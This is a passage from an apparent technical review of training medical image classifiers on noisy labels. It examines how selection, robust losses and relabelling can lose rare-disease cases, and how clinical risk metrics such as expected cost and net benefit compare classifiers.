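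None of these figures measures sensitivity. A severe case graded as moderate counts as an error on DRTiD, although the patient would still see a specialist. In the benchmark's version of CheXpert, all five classes are diseases, so an error there confuses one disease with another. The benchmark therefore gives direct evidence that selection discards correct labels of rare classes, but only indirect evidence that more patients go undiagnosed. The indirect evidence is strong for DISC on the eye datasets, where the simplest explanation of the pattern is that the network classified nearly everyone as healthy. It is weaker elsewhere. Direct counts of missed cancers exist for skin and colon images.

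### Robust losses can underfit the rare class

A robust loss can have an effect similar to discarding examples, even though it keeps them all. A loss that meets the constant-sum condition from the previous section has an upper limit, because if two non-negative penalties always add up to C, neither can exceed C. Cross-entropy has no such limit. The simplest loss that meets the condition is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label.

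The two losses differ in how strongly each image affects training. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score from which the network computes p, the probability it assigns to the given label, has size 1 − p, so an image that the network gets badly wrong has a large effect. With the loss 1 − p, the gradient has size p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. For a "diseased" label with p at 0.05, the gradients are 0.95 and 0.0475, a factor of 20. The smaller gradient is meant to limit the effect of wrong labels, but it also means the network learns very little from a correctly labeled image of a subtle lesion that it misses.

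This gets worse when the disease is rare. In the example, 88 of 1,000 images are labelled diseased. If a network cannot yet tell the images apart, training with cross-entropy brings its predicted disease probability to 0.088 for every image. Training with the loss 1 − p moves that probability towards zero instead, because each image has an equal effect and 912 push it down while only 88 push it up. As the probability approaches zero, the effect of each diseased image shrinks.

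Developers know about this problem, and SCE is a compromise that adds ordinary cross-entropy to a "reverse" version, which for a single fixed label is a multiple of 1 − p. Its results in LNMBench are mixed. On Kaggle DR+, SCE finished slightly above ordinary training overall (65.9% versus 65.6%, well within the variation between runs) but was less accurate in every grade except the healthy one. On DRTiD, it gained almost ten points and did better in every grade but one, apparently the most severe. According to the benchmark's text, SCE was the only method to finish above ordinary training on DRTiD, but the benchmark's table shows that three others did too, including CDR.

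Robust losses therefore risk underfitting rare classes, though there is less evidence for this than for the failures of selection methods. CDR also limits memorisation, but in a different way. It beat ordinary training in every DermaMNIST class at 20% noise, but at 50% noise its accuracy fell in every class.

### Guessed labels repeat the network's bias

Methods that relabel suspect images keep them in the training set, but the new labels come from the same network that flagged the images. In the worked example, suppose the method gives each of the 42 discarded images the class to which the network assigns the higher probability. The 2 obvious lesions are correctly relabeled "diseased" and the 18 healthy images are correctly relabeled "healthy", but the 22 subtle lesions are also relabeled "healthy". The share of correct labels is then 95.0%, almost what it was before any filtering, but the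 number of diseased images labeled "healthy" has risen from 30 to 50 out of 100.

DivideMix estimates a probability of disease, then "sharpens" it by pushing it away from one half. With its standard setting, an averaged disease probability p becomes p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). A diseased image at 0.30 gets a training target of 0.16, so the network learns to be more confident that the patient is healthy.

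*Robust Medical Image Classification from Noisy Labeled Data* (2022) raises a related objection, that when few labels are wrong, guessed labels can add more errors than they remove, especially on hard images. Medical datasets usually have fewer wrong labels than images gathered from the web, and the noise rate in the example is below 5%.

The bias can also grow from one training round to the next. *UNICON* (Karim, Rizve and colleagues, 2022) reports what DivideMix selected after its warm-up on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten equal classes, when 90% of the labels were wrong. It selected 1,228 images from one class and 10 from another. A network trained on such a selection guesses the neglected class's labels badly, and those guesses are used in the next round. *ProMix* (2022), which proposes another selection method, warns of a "vicious cycle" when a network selects images simply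 because it is confident about them. The selection became this uneven even though the classes were equal in size, so a disease that makes up 10% of the data starts at a disadvantage.

Using two networks helps when they make different mistakes, but it offers little protection here because both see the same few diseased images. DivideMix does include one term that would work against missed disease, by pulling the average prediction towards an equal share for each class. With two classes, that means an average predicted probability of disease of 50%, which is perhaps too strong a correction when prevalence is 10%. Li and colleagues added the term to stop the network from assigning every image to one class under heavy label noise.

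On DermaMNIST, DISC's relabelling corrected so many labels in the largest class that the network trained on nearly all of that class's images with the correct label. This gave DISC the highest accuracy in the class, while the rare classes shrank.

### Consistent errors look clean

The 28 subtle lesions that labellers marked healthy have a loss of 0.05, as low as any image in the table, because the network also classifies them as healthy. A filter therefore keeps them, a robust loss has no large loss to dampen, and a relabelling step would give them the same label. Any method that looks for disagreement between the network's predictions and the labels will miss errors that appear in both.

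*Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that labelling errors in medicine tend to depend on the class. Li and colleagues simulated such errors by giving 40% of CIFAR-10 images in certain classes the label of a similar class. The network learned the wrong labels during the warm-up and most losses dropped to nearly zero, so the two bell curves could no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones. They then added a penalty on confident predictions during the warm-up. Ma and colleagues object that this penalty also delays confident predictions for rare classes, just before the method starts using the losses to identify wrong labels.

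Experiments with many classes make robustness look easier than it is for a yes-or-no diagnosis. When half the PathMNIST labels are wrong at random, the errors spread over eight other classes, so the correct label is still eight times as common as any single wrong one. With two classes, every wrong label names the same other class, so at 50% noise the labels carry no information. *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels* (2024) cites a similar theoretical limit for class-dependent noise, which can be as low as 50% when errors concentrate on few classes. Its experiments on medical images showed low robustness to such noise.

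Han and colleagues likewise note that once more than half of a class's examples carry the same wrong label, no method can learn the class without further assumptions. The worked example is past that point, since labellers missed 56% of the subtle lesions, and CheXpert's pneumonia labels may be too.

### Selecting within each class

One remedy is to compare each image only with others that have the same label. Karim and colleagues' method, UNICON, averages the predictions of two networks and measures how far each average is from the image's label using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. It sets a cut-off based on the average divergence and calculates the share R of all images that fall below it. It then keeps the share R of each class with the lowest divergence. The rejected images get guessed labels. An extra loss, which needs no labels, trains the network to recognise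 altered copies of the same image.

The paper gives two versions of the selection step. The algorithm keeps the same share R of each class, while the text describes keeping the same number from each class, or the whole class if it is too small. The two versions are equivalent when the classes are the same size, but they differ on the 1,000 images of the example. With R at 95%, the equal-share version discards only about 4 of the 88 "diseased" labels, so about 20 of the 22 correctly labelled subtle lesions are kept. The equal-number version would take up to 475 images per class, so it would keep all 88 "diseased" labels and discard almost half of the "healthy" ones.

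Either version keeps the subtle lesions but also keeps nearly all of the 18 false "diseased" labels. This is usually better for patients, since those labels lead to false alarms, while losing the lesions would lead to missed disease.

On CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, UNICON reached 90.8% accuracy with its balancing step and 85.5% without it. At 50% noise, the step added only 1.3 points. These results come from balanced sets of everyday photographs, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equal classes may be too restrictive for a dataset with extreme imbalance.

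Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection*. On a version of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they made the largest class 20 times the size of the smallest and set the noise rate at 40%. Some correctly labelled images from rare classes then had larger losses than mislabelled images from common ones. Their method selects the same number of images from each class, as UNICON's text describes. This lets in wrong labels from the rare classes, so they blend the selected images with one another, weighted by the network's confidence, to reduce the effect of those labels.

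*ProMix* also selects class by class. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) adjusts a separate threshold for each class during training and checks each image against its nearest neighbours. None of this helps with subtle cases within a class. If obvious and subtle lesions share the label "diseased", a strict cut-off within that label still discards the subtle ones first. UNICON's equal-share version keeps the subtle lesions in the example only because R is high.

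Ma and colleagues tested a version of the idea on real medical label errors. Their modification, MedSSL, makes three changes to DISC or DivideMix. It replaces the penalty on confident predictions with label smoothing, which trains the network to predict with slightly less than certainty. It adds SCE's reverse cross-entropy to the loss on the selected images. It also sets each class's confidence threshold according to the class's size, with lower thresholds for smaller classes. The printed formula gives smaller classes higher thresholds, presumably because of a misprint.

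MedSSL raised DISC's final accuracy from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. These were the highest final accuracies in the comparison. DivideMix also improved with MedSSL but remained less accurate than ordinary training on Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert. When the methods were compared at their best point in training instead of at the end, ordinary training was still the most accurate on Kaggle DR+, and SCE was the most accurate on CheXpert. These are again overall accuracies, and Ma and colleagues report neither per-class results for MedSSL nor a test of the thresholds alone, so the gain could have come from the common classes.

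### Asking an expert about the discarded images

The remaining option is to have a person check the doubtful labels. In *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) first run a modified Co-teaching, then send the most informative of the rejected images to an expert over eight rounds. The modified version selects some images by how much the network's sensitivity to their features fluctuates over recent training passes, rather than by loss, and treats steady images as correctly labelled. An image from a rare class can have a high loss and still be steady.

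They tested the method on ISIC-2019, a set of skin images in eight classes, and on colorectal tissue images, with some classes reduced to make them rare. They measured the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and weights every class equally. With 40% of the 17,731 ISIC-2019 training labels wrong (about 7,100), correcting 3,152 was enough to match the score of a network trained on correct labels (0.767). On the tissue images, correcting 300 to 400 of 15,924 labels was enough, although 70% to 80% of the labels were wrong.

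These are the most encouraging results for rare classes here, because good performance on a common class can't hide poor performance on a rare one in this score. The selection step alone achieved much less. With half the ISIC-2019 labels wrong, standard Co-teaching overlooked dermatofibroma, a rare and benign skin growth, when selecting images with reliable labels. With the added criterion, recall was still only 0.10 for dermatofibroma and 0.37 for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The paper links these figures to the selection of training images, so they may not measure the finished classifier's sensitivity.

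The criterion also needs tuning. The best setting used it for every selected image on the tissue set, for a fifth of them on ISIC-2019 at 50% noise, and for none at 40% noise. Khanal and colleagues had a correctly labeled validation set, which a hospital with noisy data may lack. In an older cleaning method that they adapted for comparison, Co-teaching kept treating the same images as correctly labeled even after the expert had corrected others.

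A reviewer for MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that published the paper, objected that real label errors may not be uniform or random. Khanal and colleagues replied that random flips are standard practice and left other kinds of noise to future work. The objection is serious because their simulated expert always restored the correct label, and random flips rarely produce wrong labels that match the network's predictions.

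In the worked example, an expert who reads all 42 rejected images restores the 22 subtle lesions and corrects the 20 real errors, which undoes the harm the filter did. The 28 subtle lesions labelled "healthy" keep that label, because the filter never sent them for review. To find them, the expert would have to reread the images that both the labellers and the network classified as healthy, and only about one in 33 of those shows disease.

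## What do clinical risk metrics show that accuracy does not?

A clinical risk metric measures the total harm from a classifier's errors, whereas accuracy reflects only how many there are. This matters for noise-robust training because a method can gain accuracy by classifying more patients as healthy, as DISC appeared to do on retinal photographs. A risk metric also shows whether patients would be better off if doctors ignored the classifier and sent everyone for the follow-up test.

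### Expected cost

Two more hypothetical classifiers, C and D, each classify 1,000 test images, 200 of which show disease. C has a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.86, while D has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.62. C makes 188 errors and D makes 332, so C's accuracy is 0.812 and D's is 0.668. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.74.

Expected cost is the total harm of the errors divided by the number of cases:

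expected cost = (cost of a false negative × false negatives + cost of a false positive × false positives) ÷ number of cases.

Some papers call the expected cost global risk. "Cost" here means any harm to the patient, not only money. It is measured in units of the harm from one false positive, so a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs r, the cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) adopts a cost model in which the cost of a false negative is the benefit of treatment minus its burdens, because a patient whose disease is missed loses the benefit but avoids the burdens.

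The table compares C and D at a cost ratio of 20 with two rules that ignore the image.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 76 | 112 | 0.812 | 0.74 | 1.63 |
| Classifier D | 28 | 304 | 0.668 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 800 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Flag nobody | 200 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 4.00 |

D's total misclassification cost is about half of C's, but flagging every patient has a lower cost than either. D clears 524 patients, of whom 28, or 5.3%, are diseased. At a cost ratio of 20, flagging a patient is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. On average, the patients D clears exceed that threshold and should therefore get follow-up. D's scores may still be useful with a different threshold.

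The lowest-cost option depends on the cost ratio. It is flagging nobody below a ratio of 0.9, C from 0.9 to 4, D from 4 to 17.7, and flagging everyone above 17.7. Accuracy corresponds to a ratio of 1, so C has the highest accuracy.

### Net benefit

Medical statisticians more often use net benefit, the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the weight as t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. Since the best threshold is 1/(1 + r), the weight is simply 1/r:

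net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/(r × n),

where n is the number of patients. True positives are the diseased patients minus the misses, so true positives/n equals the prevalence minus false negatives/n. Substituting that gives

net benefit = prevalence − (r × false negatives + false positives)/(r × n).

The last term is the expected cost divided by r. When a false positive costs 1, then,

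expected cost ÷ cost ratio = prevalence − net benefit.

For D, the left side (0.864/20) and the right side (0.2 − 0.1568) both equal 0.0432. Flores and colleagues prove the same relation with costs on a different scale. The two measures therefore always rank classifiers in the same order at a given prevalence and cost ratio. Net benefit is zero when nobody is flagged and equals the prevalence for a perfect classifier.

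Van Calster and colleagues use a real example, the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and which surgeons can use to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, and a threshold of 10% produced 20 misses and 164 false alarms. At the matching cost ratio of 9, the model has a net benefit of 0.443 and an expected cost of 0.385, compared with 0.428 and 0.515 if every woman had extensive surgery. The model therefore helps, although the gain in net benefit is small. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional false alarms.

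A decision curve repeats this comparison across a range of thresholds. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable for ADNEX, and the model had a higher net benefit than either reference rule throughout that range.

Net benefit uses the threshold implied by the cost ratio, here 10%, whereas researchers using expected cost often search the test data for the threshold that minimises it. For ADNEX, that threshold was 6%, which reduced the expected cost to 0.35. It was below 10% because the model underestimated the risk, and the group had 23% more malignant tumours than predicted. Searching for a threshold can compensate for inaccurate probabilities, but it can also hide the fact that they are inaccurate.

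### When accuracy improves because the probabilities are wrong

A classifier trained on labels that miss disease underestimates risk, and this can raise its accuracy. Suppose 100 patients each have a 12% probability of disease, and a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, which sets the threshold for flagging a patient at 10%. A classifier that estimates the probability correctly flags all 100 patients, causing 88 false alarms at a cost of 88. If labellers had missed 30% of diseased images and reported no false positives, the classifier would learn a probability of 8.4% and clear all 100 patients. It would miss 12 cases at a cost of 108, but its accuracy in the group would be 88% instead of 12%.

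Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the right one. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures and find that every measure based on counts of right and wrong classifications fails this test, unless the threshold is 0.5 or equals the prevalence. For example, when they corrected the ADNEX model's probabilities for real patients, sensitivity rose, but accuracy and most other summary measures of classification got worse.

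### The cost ratio implied by balanced accuracy

Researchers often recommend balanced accuracy for rare diseases because a classifier can't score well by labeling every patient healthy. But balanced accuracy implies a cost ratio of (1 − prevalence)/prevalence. At 20% prevalence the ratio is 4, which is why C and D tie on balanced accuracy and have equal expected costs at a ratio of 4. At 0.5% prevalence the implied ratio is 199.

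Only the number of patients who are ill changes between those two figures. Van Calster and colleagues object that prevalence describes a population, while the cost ratio depends on what doctors do with the result. How common a disease is does not determine how severe it is.

AUC has a similar problem. Flores and colleagues show that, for a model with correct probabilities, AUC amounts to an average of the cost of errors over many thresholds, with weights that come from the model's own scores. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* raises the same objection for CT scans of the colon, where patients and doctors value finding disease far more than avoiding false alarms.

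Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, combine prevalence and harm in one number, the "risk ratio". It is the cost ratio times the number of diseased patients, divided by the number of healthy ones. Balanced accuracy corresponds to a risk ratio of 1. For the 1,000 images above, a cost ratio of 20 gives a risk ratio of 5.

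They then estimated the harm from using the wrong ratio. They wrote formulas for how the miss rate and the false-alarm rate change with the threshold, in four versions from strong to weak, rather than training a classifier. For each version, they took the best threshold for a risk ratio of 1 and calculated its expected cost when the true ratio was 10. This cost was 98% higher than that of the best threshold for a ratio of 10 in the strongest version, and 196% higher in the weakest.

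The 196% figure mostly shows that a mediocre classifier is a poor substitute for testing everyone when misses are weighted so heavily. At its original threshold, the weakest version has a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% each. Its best threshold for a risk ratio of 10 flags about 96% of healthy patients, so its cost is almost the same as that of flagging everyone. In the same simulation, the excess stayed below 12% when the true ratio was between one half and 2, so a developer who can estimate the ratio to within a factor of two loses little.

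### What researchers report, and what they are advised to report

Few papers use clinical risk metrics. Haimerl and Reich searched a medical database in November 2022 for studies that evaluated binary classifiers, and read the 30 most recent ones that met their criteria. Only one, on acute coronary syndrome, took the costs of errors into account. With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as about 15%, which would still be low. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at the two general conferences reported accuracy, while AUC was the most common measure at the health conference.

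Recent guidance goes further than practice, though not always as far as costs. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) is a framework for choosing performance measures in biomedical image analysis, developed by more than 70 experts. Haimerl and Reich point out that it mentions net benefit and expected cost but gives no concrete advice on how to set the weights. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the work by Van Calster and colleagues, recommends four things for every medical prediction model:

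- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease

The case for using a range of thresholds is strongest where doctors disagree. Tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects, and Flores and colleagues found recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it of 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of 59, 49 and 32. They compared four models that predict breast cancer from risk factors, one of them tuned to a 2% threshold. The tuned model scored worst when they averaged the cost over all possible thresholds, but between 1.66% and 3%, the only range that mattered for the prescription, it scored 18% better than any other model.

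In *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Two of the networks had nearly the same accuracy, at 77.3% and 76.9%, but their average costs were 1.42 and 2.18. These averages come from a table in which the costs of errors rise by factors of ten. Calling a healthy patient's X-ray pneumonia costs 1, because the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics. Missing pneumonia costs 100, as does mistaking tuberculosis for pneumonia. Missing tuberculosis costs 1,000, because the disease can destroy the lungs and infect others.

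Wiggerthale and colleagues rescale expected cost so that a perfect classifier scores 1 and the worst possible one scores 0. The better network scores 0.85, but with their costs and prevalence estimates, a rule that ignores the X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia in every patient would score 0.93. Either the costs don't describe what doctors want, or none of the three networks is worth using. The dataset also makes the task artificial, because all the pneumonia images came from children aged one to five and the tuberculosis images mostly from adults.

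A scale from 0 to 1 makes this problem easy to overlook, since 0.85 looks like a good mark. For classifiers C and D the corresponding score is

(specificity + R × sensitivity)/(1 + R),

where R is the risk ratio. At a cost ratio of 20 it gives D 0.82 and the flag-everyone rule 0.83. The 2025 paper prints this formula with the two weights exchanged, so anyone who copies it will penalise false alarms most heavily when misses are the greater harm.

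### How many false alarms is one miss worth?

One way to find the cost ratio is to ask the people whom the errors would affect. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between standard CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, and an "enhanced" version that found more disease but caused more false alarms. The enhanced scan raised the sensitivity for cancer from 85% to 95%, which meant one more cancer found among 5,000 people. Its specificity varied between questions, from 95% to 10%, and the researchers recorded the largest fall in specificity that each participant would accept.

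The median participant accepted 2,250 additional false alarms to detect one additional cancer. The median was 4,250 for patients and 1,250 for professionals. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median across both groups was 6. When cancer was at stake, a quarter of the participants preferred the more sensitive scan however many false alarms it caused. Boone and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which women accepted 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer.

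The table sets these answers beside ratios that come from clinical thresholds and expert ratings.

| Decision | Where the ratio comes from | Cost ratio | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour | clinicians, in Van Calster and colleagues | 1.5 to 19 | 40% to 5% |
| Follow-up of a possible bowel polyp | patients and professionals, in Boone and colleagues | 6 | 14% |
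| Tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer | guidelines and literature, in Flores and colleagues | 32 to 59 | 3% to 1.66% |
| Treatment for possible pneumonia | severity ratings, in Wiggerthale and colleagues | 100 | 1% |
| Follow-up of a mammogram | women surveyed, cited by Boone and colleagues | 500 | 0.2% |
| Colonoscopy for possible bowel cancer | patients and professionals, in Boone and colleagues | 2,250 | 0.04% |

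Part of this spread reflects real differences in harm. A false alarm can mean major surgery for a woman with an ovarian tumour but only a second examination after a mammogram. Missing a polyp also does much less harm on average than missing a cancer.

Another part of the difference between the ratios may come from how the researchers asked the question. Participants accepted a median fall in specificity of 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps, a threefold difference, but the ratios of 2,250 and 6 differ by a factor of 375. The remaining factor of 125 arises because, among 5,000 people, a ten-point gain in sensitivity finds one more person with cancer but 125 more with polyps. Participants saw both percentages and counts, and if they paid more attention to the percentages, the ratio for cancer is far too high. The ratio for polyps also seems to have been calculated by applying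 the loss of specificity to all 5,000 people. Applying it only to the 3,750 without polyps gives 4.5.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with the harms. A false alarm led to an unnecessary colonoscopy, which the researchers said perforates the bowel in one case in 500. At that rate, 2,250 false alarms would cause four or five perforations for each additional cancer found. At the patients' ratio of 4,250, sending everyone straight to colonoscopy would have a lower expected cost than either scan. Some people may want that, but others may have reacted to the word "cancer". About a third of the participants who were unwilling to trade began to do so when Boone and colleagues reminded them of the harms. The patients' median was also the largest number of false alarms on offer, so it is not a precise estimate.

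Later studies describe more of the consequences. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) had 250 women choose between hypothetical tests that differed in deaths, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosis. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave two samples of the UK public similar choices, with both diagnoses and deaths prevented as benefits. Separating deaths from missed cancers is an improvement, because the harm of a miss depends on whether earlier treatment would have helped. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review for a Canadian task force, suggests that many people value detection for reasons other than overall survival. In two studies with 1,019 participants, more than three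 quarters of patients aged 50 to 69 thought it beneficial to reduce deaths from breast cancer even if total deaths stayed the same, but the reviewers rate this evidence as low certainty.

None of this justifies a universal cost ratio. A ratio of 20 is a reasonable illustration for a diagnosis with a moderately invasive follow-up, but a developer needs a ratio for the specific disease, follow-up and patients.

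### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient, such as a cancer that grows too slowly to cause symptoms. The diagnosis is correct, so it counts as a true positive in the usual confusion matrix. It therefore adds no harm to expected cost and counts fully toward net benefit, even if the patient has an unnecessary operation.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 diseased patients in the example have a harmless form, and that the classifiers detect both forms at the same rate. Missing a harmless case has no penalty, and finding one has the same penalty as five false alarms because it leads to unnecessary treatment. Missing a harmful case still has a penalty of 20.

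D now misses 21 harmful cases and finds 43 harmless ones. Its expected cost is (21 × 20 + 304 + 43 × 5)/1,000, or 0.94. Flagging everyone has an expected cost of (800 + 50 × 5)/1,000, or 1.05, so D now ranks ahead of it, reversing the earlier order. C still comes last at 1.41.

Overdiagnosis weakens the case for maximum sensitivity, but developers can't tell how much from labels that record only "diseased" or "healthy". They would need to know what happened to patients whose disease went untreated, or at least have labels that separate aggressive disease from slow-growing disease.

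### The same classifier at a different prevalence

Classifier E has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.48. Its balanced accuracy, 0.73, is slightly below that of C and D. The table shows expected costs at a cost ratio of 20 for a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease and a screening programme where 0.5% do.

| | Clinic, 20% diseased | Screening, 0.5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 1.63 | 0.18 |
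| Classifier D | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Classifier E | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Flag everyone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Flag nobody | 4.00 | 0.10 |

E is the best choice in the clinic, but in the screening programme its expected cost is five times that of flagging nobody. E's expected cost is nearly the same in both settings, 0.50 and 0.52, so this figure alone would not reveal the problem. For every 1,000 patients in the clinic, E misses 4 who have the disease and raises 416 false alarms. In the screening programme, only 5 in 1,000 patients have the disease, and E raises about 517 false alarms while finding nearly all of them.

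A classifier beats the flag-everyone rule when specificity/(1 − sensitivity) exceeds the risk ratio R, and beats the flag-nobody rule when sensitivity/(1 − specificity) exceeds 1/R. In the clinic R is 5, and the first quotient is 24 for E, 4.4 for D and 2.3 for C, so only E of these three beats flagging everyone. In the screening programme R is about 0.1, so the second quotient has to exceed 9.95. Even C reaches only 4.4, and E reaches 1.9, so neither beats flagging nobody.

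Whether E helps depends on both the prevalence and the cost ratio, so it can be useful even when prevalence is low. If one miss counted as much as 500 false alarms, as in the mammography study, E's cost in the screening programme would be 0.57, compared with 1.00 for flagging everyone and 2.50 for flagging nobody.

Medical test sets often contain far more disease than the population that will use the classifier. Wiggerthale and colleagues correct for this by weighting the error rates within each class by the real prevalence. Tuberculosis appeared in 41% of their test images, but they estimate its prevalence among emergency patients with a suspected lung infection at about 1%. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population. They may not, because screening reaches people at an earlier stage, when lesions are fainter and easier to miss.

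### What a single figure can hide

Risk metrics depend on correct test labels as much as accuracy does, and label errors can make a harmful classifier look helpful. Suppose the people who labelled the 1,000 test images missed 30% of the diseased ones, and their errors are unrelated to D's. Sixty diseased patients then count as healthy. D appears to have about 20 misses instead of 28, and about 356 false alarms instead of 304, because its correct flags on most of those 60 patients now count as false alarms. D appears to be better than flagging everyone, with an expected cost of 0.75 compared with 0.86, but it is actually worse, because the true costs are 0.86 for D and 0.80 for flagging everyone.

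van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can rank patients well and give accurate probabilities after deployment and still harm them. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, those patients may do badly because of the prediction, which then appears correct in the records.

Expected cost is an average, so it does not show which patients a classifier misses. In the earlier example of 50 obvious and 50 subtle lesions, a classifier that misses every subtle lesion has the same expected cost as one that misses half of each kind, if their false alarms are equal. Doctors would probably have noticed the obvious lesions anyway, so the first classifier helps them much less. Reporting results separately for subtle disease, or for each type of disease, would show this difference.

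Even with correct labels and a sensible cost ratio, two very different classifiers can have the same score. Classifier F has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.88. In the clinic it misses 20 patients and raises 96 false alarms, compared with 4 and 416 for E. F therefore misses 16 more patients but spares 320 others a false alarm. At a cost ratio of 20, both have an expected cost of 0.496 and a net benefit of 0.1752, but they tie only at that ratio. F has the lower expected cost at a ratio of 10 (0.30, compared with 0.46 for E), and E has the lower expected cost at a ratio of 50 (0.62, compared with 1.10 for F).

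Van Calster and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as optional additions to their recommended measures. For a classifier trained on noisy labels, studies should have to report the numbers of misses and false alarms, along with the numbers of diseased and healthy patients tested. If a hospital knows that E missed 4 of 200 diseased patients and flagged 416 of 800 healthy ones, it can recalculate the expected cost using its own prevalence and cost ratio, which it can't do from the expected cost of 0.50 alone.

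## How do unequal error costs enter training, and is moving the threshold enough?

Developers can build the ratio of error costs into a classifier's training, or train it as usual and then change the threshold above which it flags a patient. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, list both options for radiology without preferring either. An ideal model would make the same decisions either way. Deep networks differ from the ideal in ways that mostly favour moving the threshold, though the choice is less clear for very rare diseases. This comparison assumes for now that every label is correct, because wrong labels also change which cost weights are right.

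### The cost-optimal threshold

The best threshold on the disease probability is still 1/(1 + r), which is 1/21, or about 4.8%, at a cost ratio r of 20. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that allows for the costs of correct decisions:

threshold = (FP − TN) / (FP − TN + FN − TP),

where each pair of letters stands for the cost of that outcome (FP for a false positive, TN for a true negative, and so on). Suppose a missed cancer costs 25, a cancer found and treated costs 5, a needless biopsy costs 1 and clearing a healthy patient costs nothing. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 20). The cost ratio is 20, not 25, because finding the cancer doesn't remove all of its harm. Four costs go in, but only this one ratio affects the decision.

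### Three ways to apply it

A cost-weighted loss multiplies the penalty on diseased images by r. If p is the network's predicted probability of disease, weighted cross-entropy is

−r × log p for a diseased image, and −log(1 − p) for a healthy one.

The network computes its prediction p from a score s, where p = 1/(1 + e^−s), and training changes s. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is −r(1 − p) for a diseased image and p for a healthy one. A negative gradient means training raises the score. At a ratio r of 20 and a prediction p of 0.05, the gradient for a diseased image is −19, compared with −0.95 without the weight. The gradient for a healthy image is 0.05 either way.

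To see where these forces balance, take 21 images that look alike, one of them diseased. The diseased image pulls the score up with a force of 20(1 − p), and the 20 healthy ones push it down with a combined force of 20p. The two are equal when p is 0.5. The true disease probability in the group is 1/21, so the weighted network reaches its default threshold of 0.5 exactly where the cost-optimal rule starts to flag. In general, an image with disease probability η gets the output

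q = rη / (rη + 1 − η).

Natarajan and colleagues give the formal guarantee for correct labels, which covers weighted versions of the logistic, hinge and squared losses.

Resampling changes the training set instead of the loss. Elkan proves that to make a classifier's 0.5 threshold correspond to a desired threshold t, the developer should multiply the number of healthy images by t/(1 − t), which is 1/r at a cost ratio of r. With 200 diseased images, 800 healthy images and a ratio of 20, the developer can keep 40 randomly chosen healthy images, or use all 800 and include each diseased image 20 times. Copying the diseased images avoids discarding 95% of the healthy ones.

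The simplest option is to train with an ordinary loss and flag every image whose predicted probability exceeds 1/21. The table shows that the three methods agree if the network learns the probabilities perfectly.

| Disease probability (output with an ordinary loss) | Output after weighting or resampling | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | clear |
| 4% | 45% | clear |
| 5% | 51% | flag |
| 10% | 69% | flag |
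| 30% | 90% | flag |

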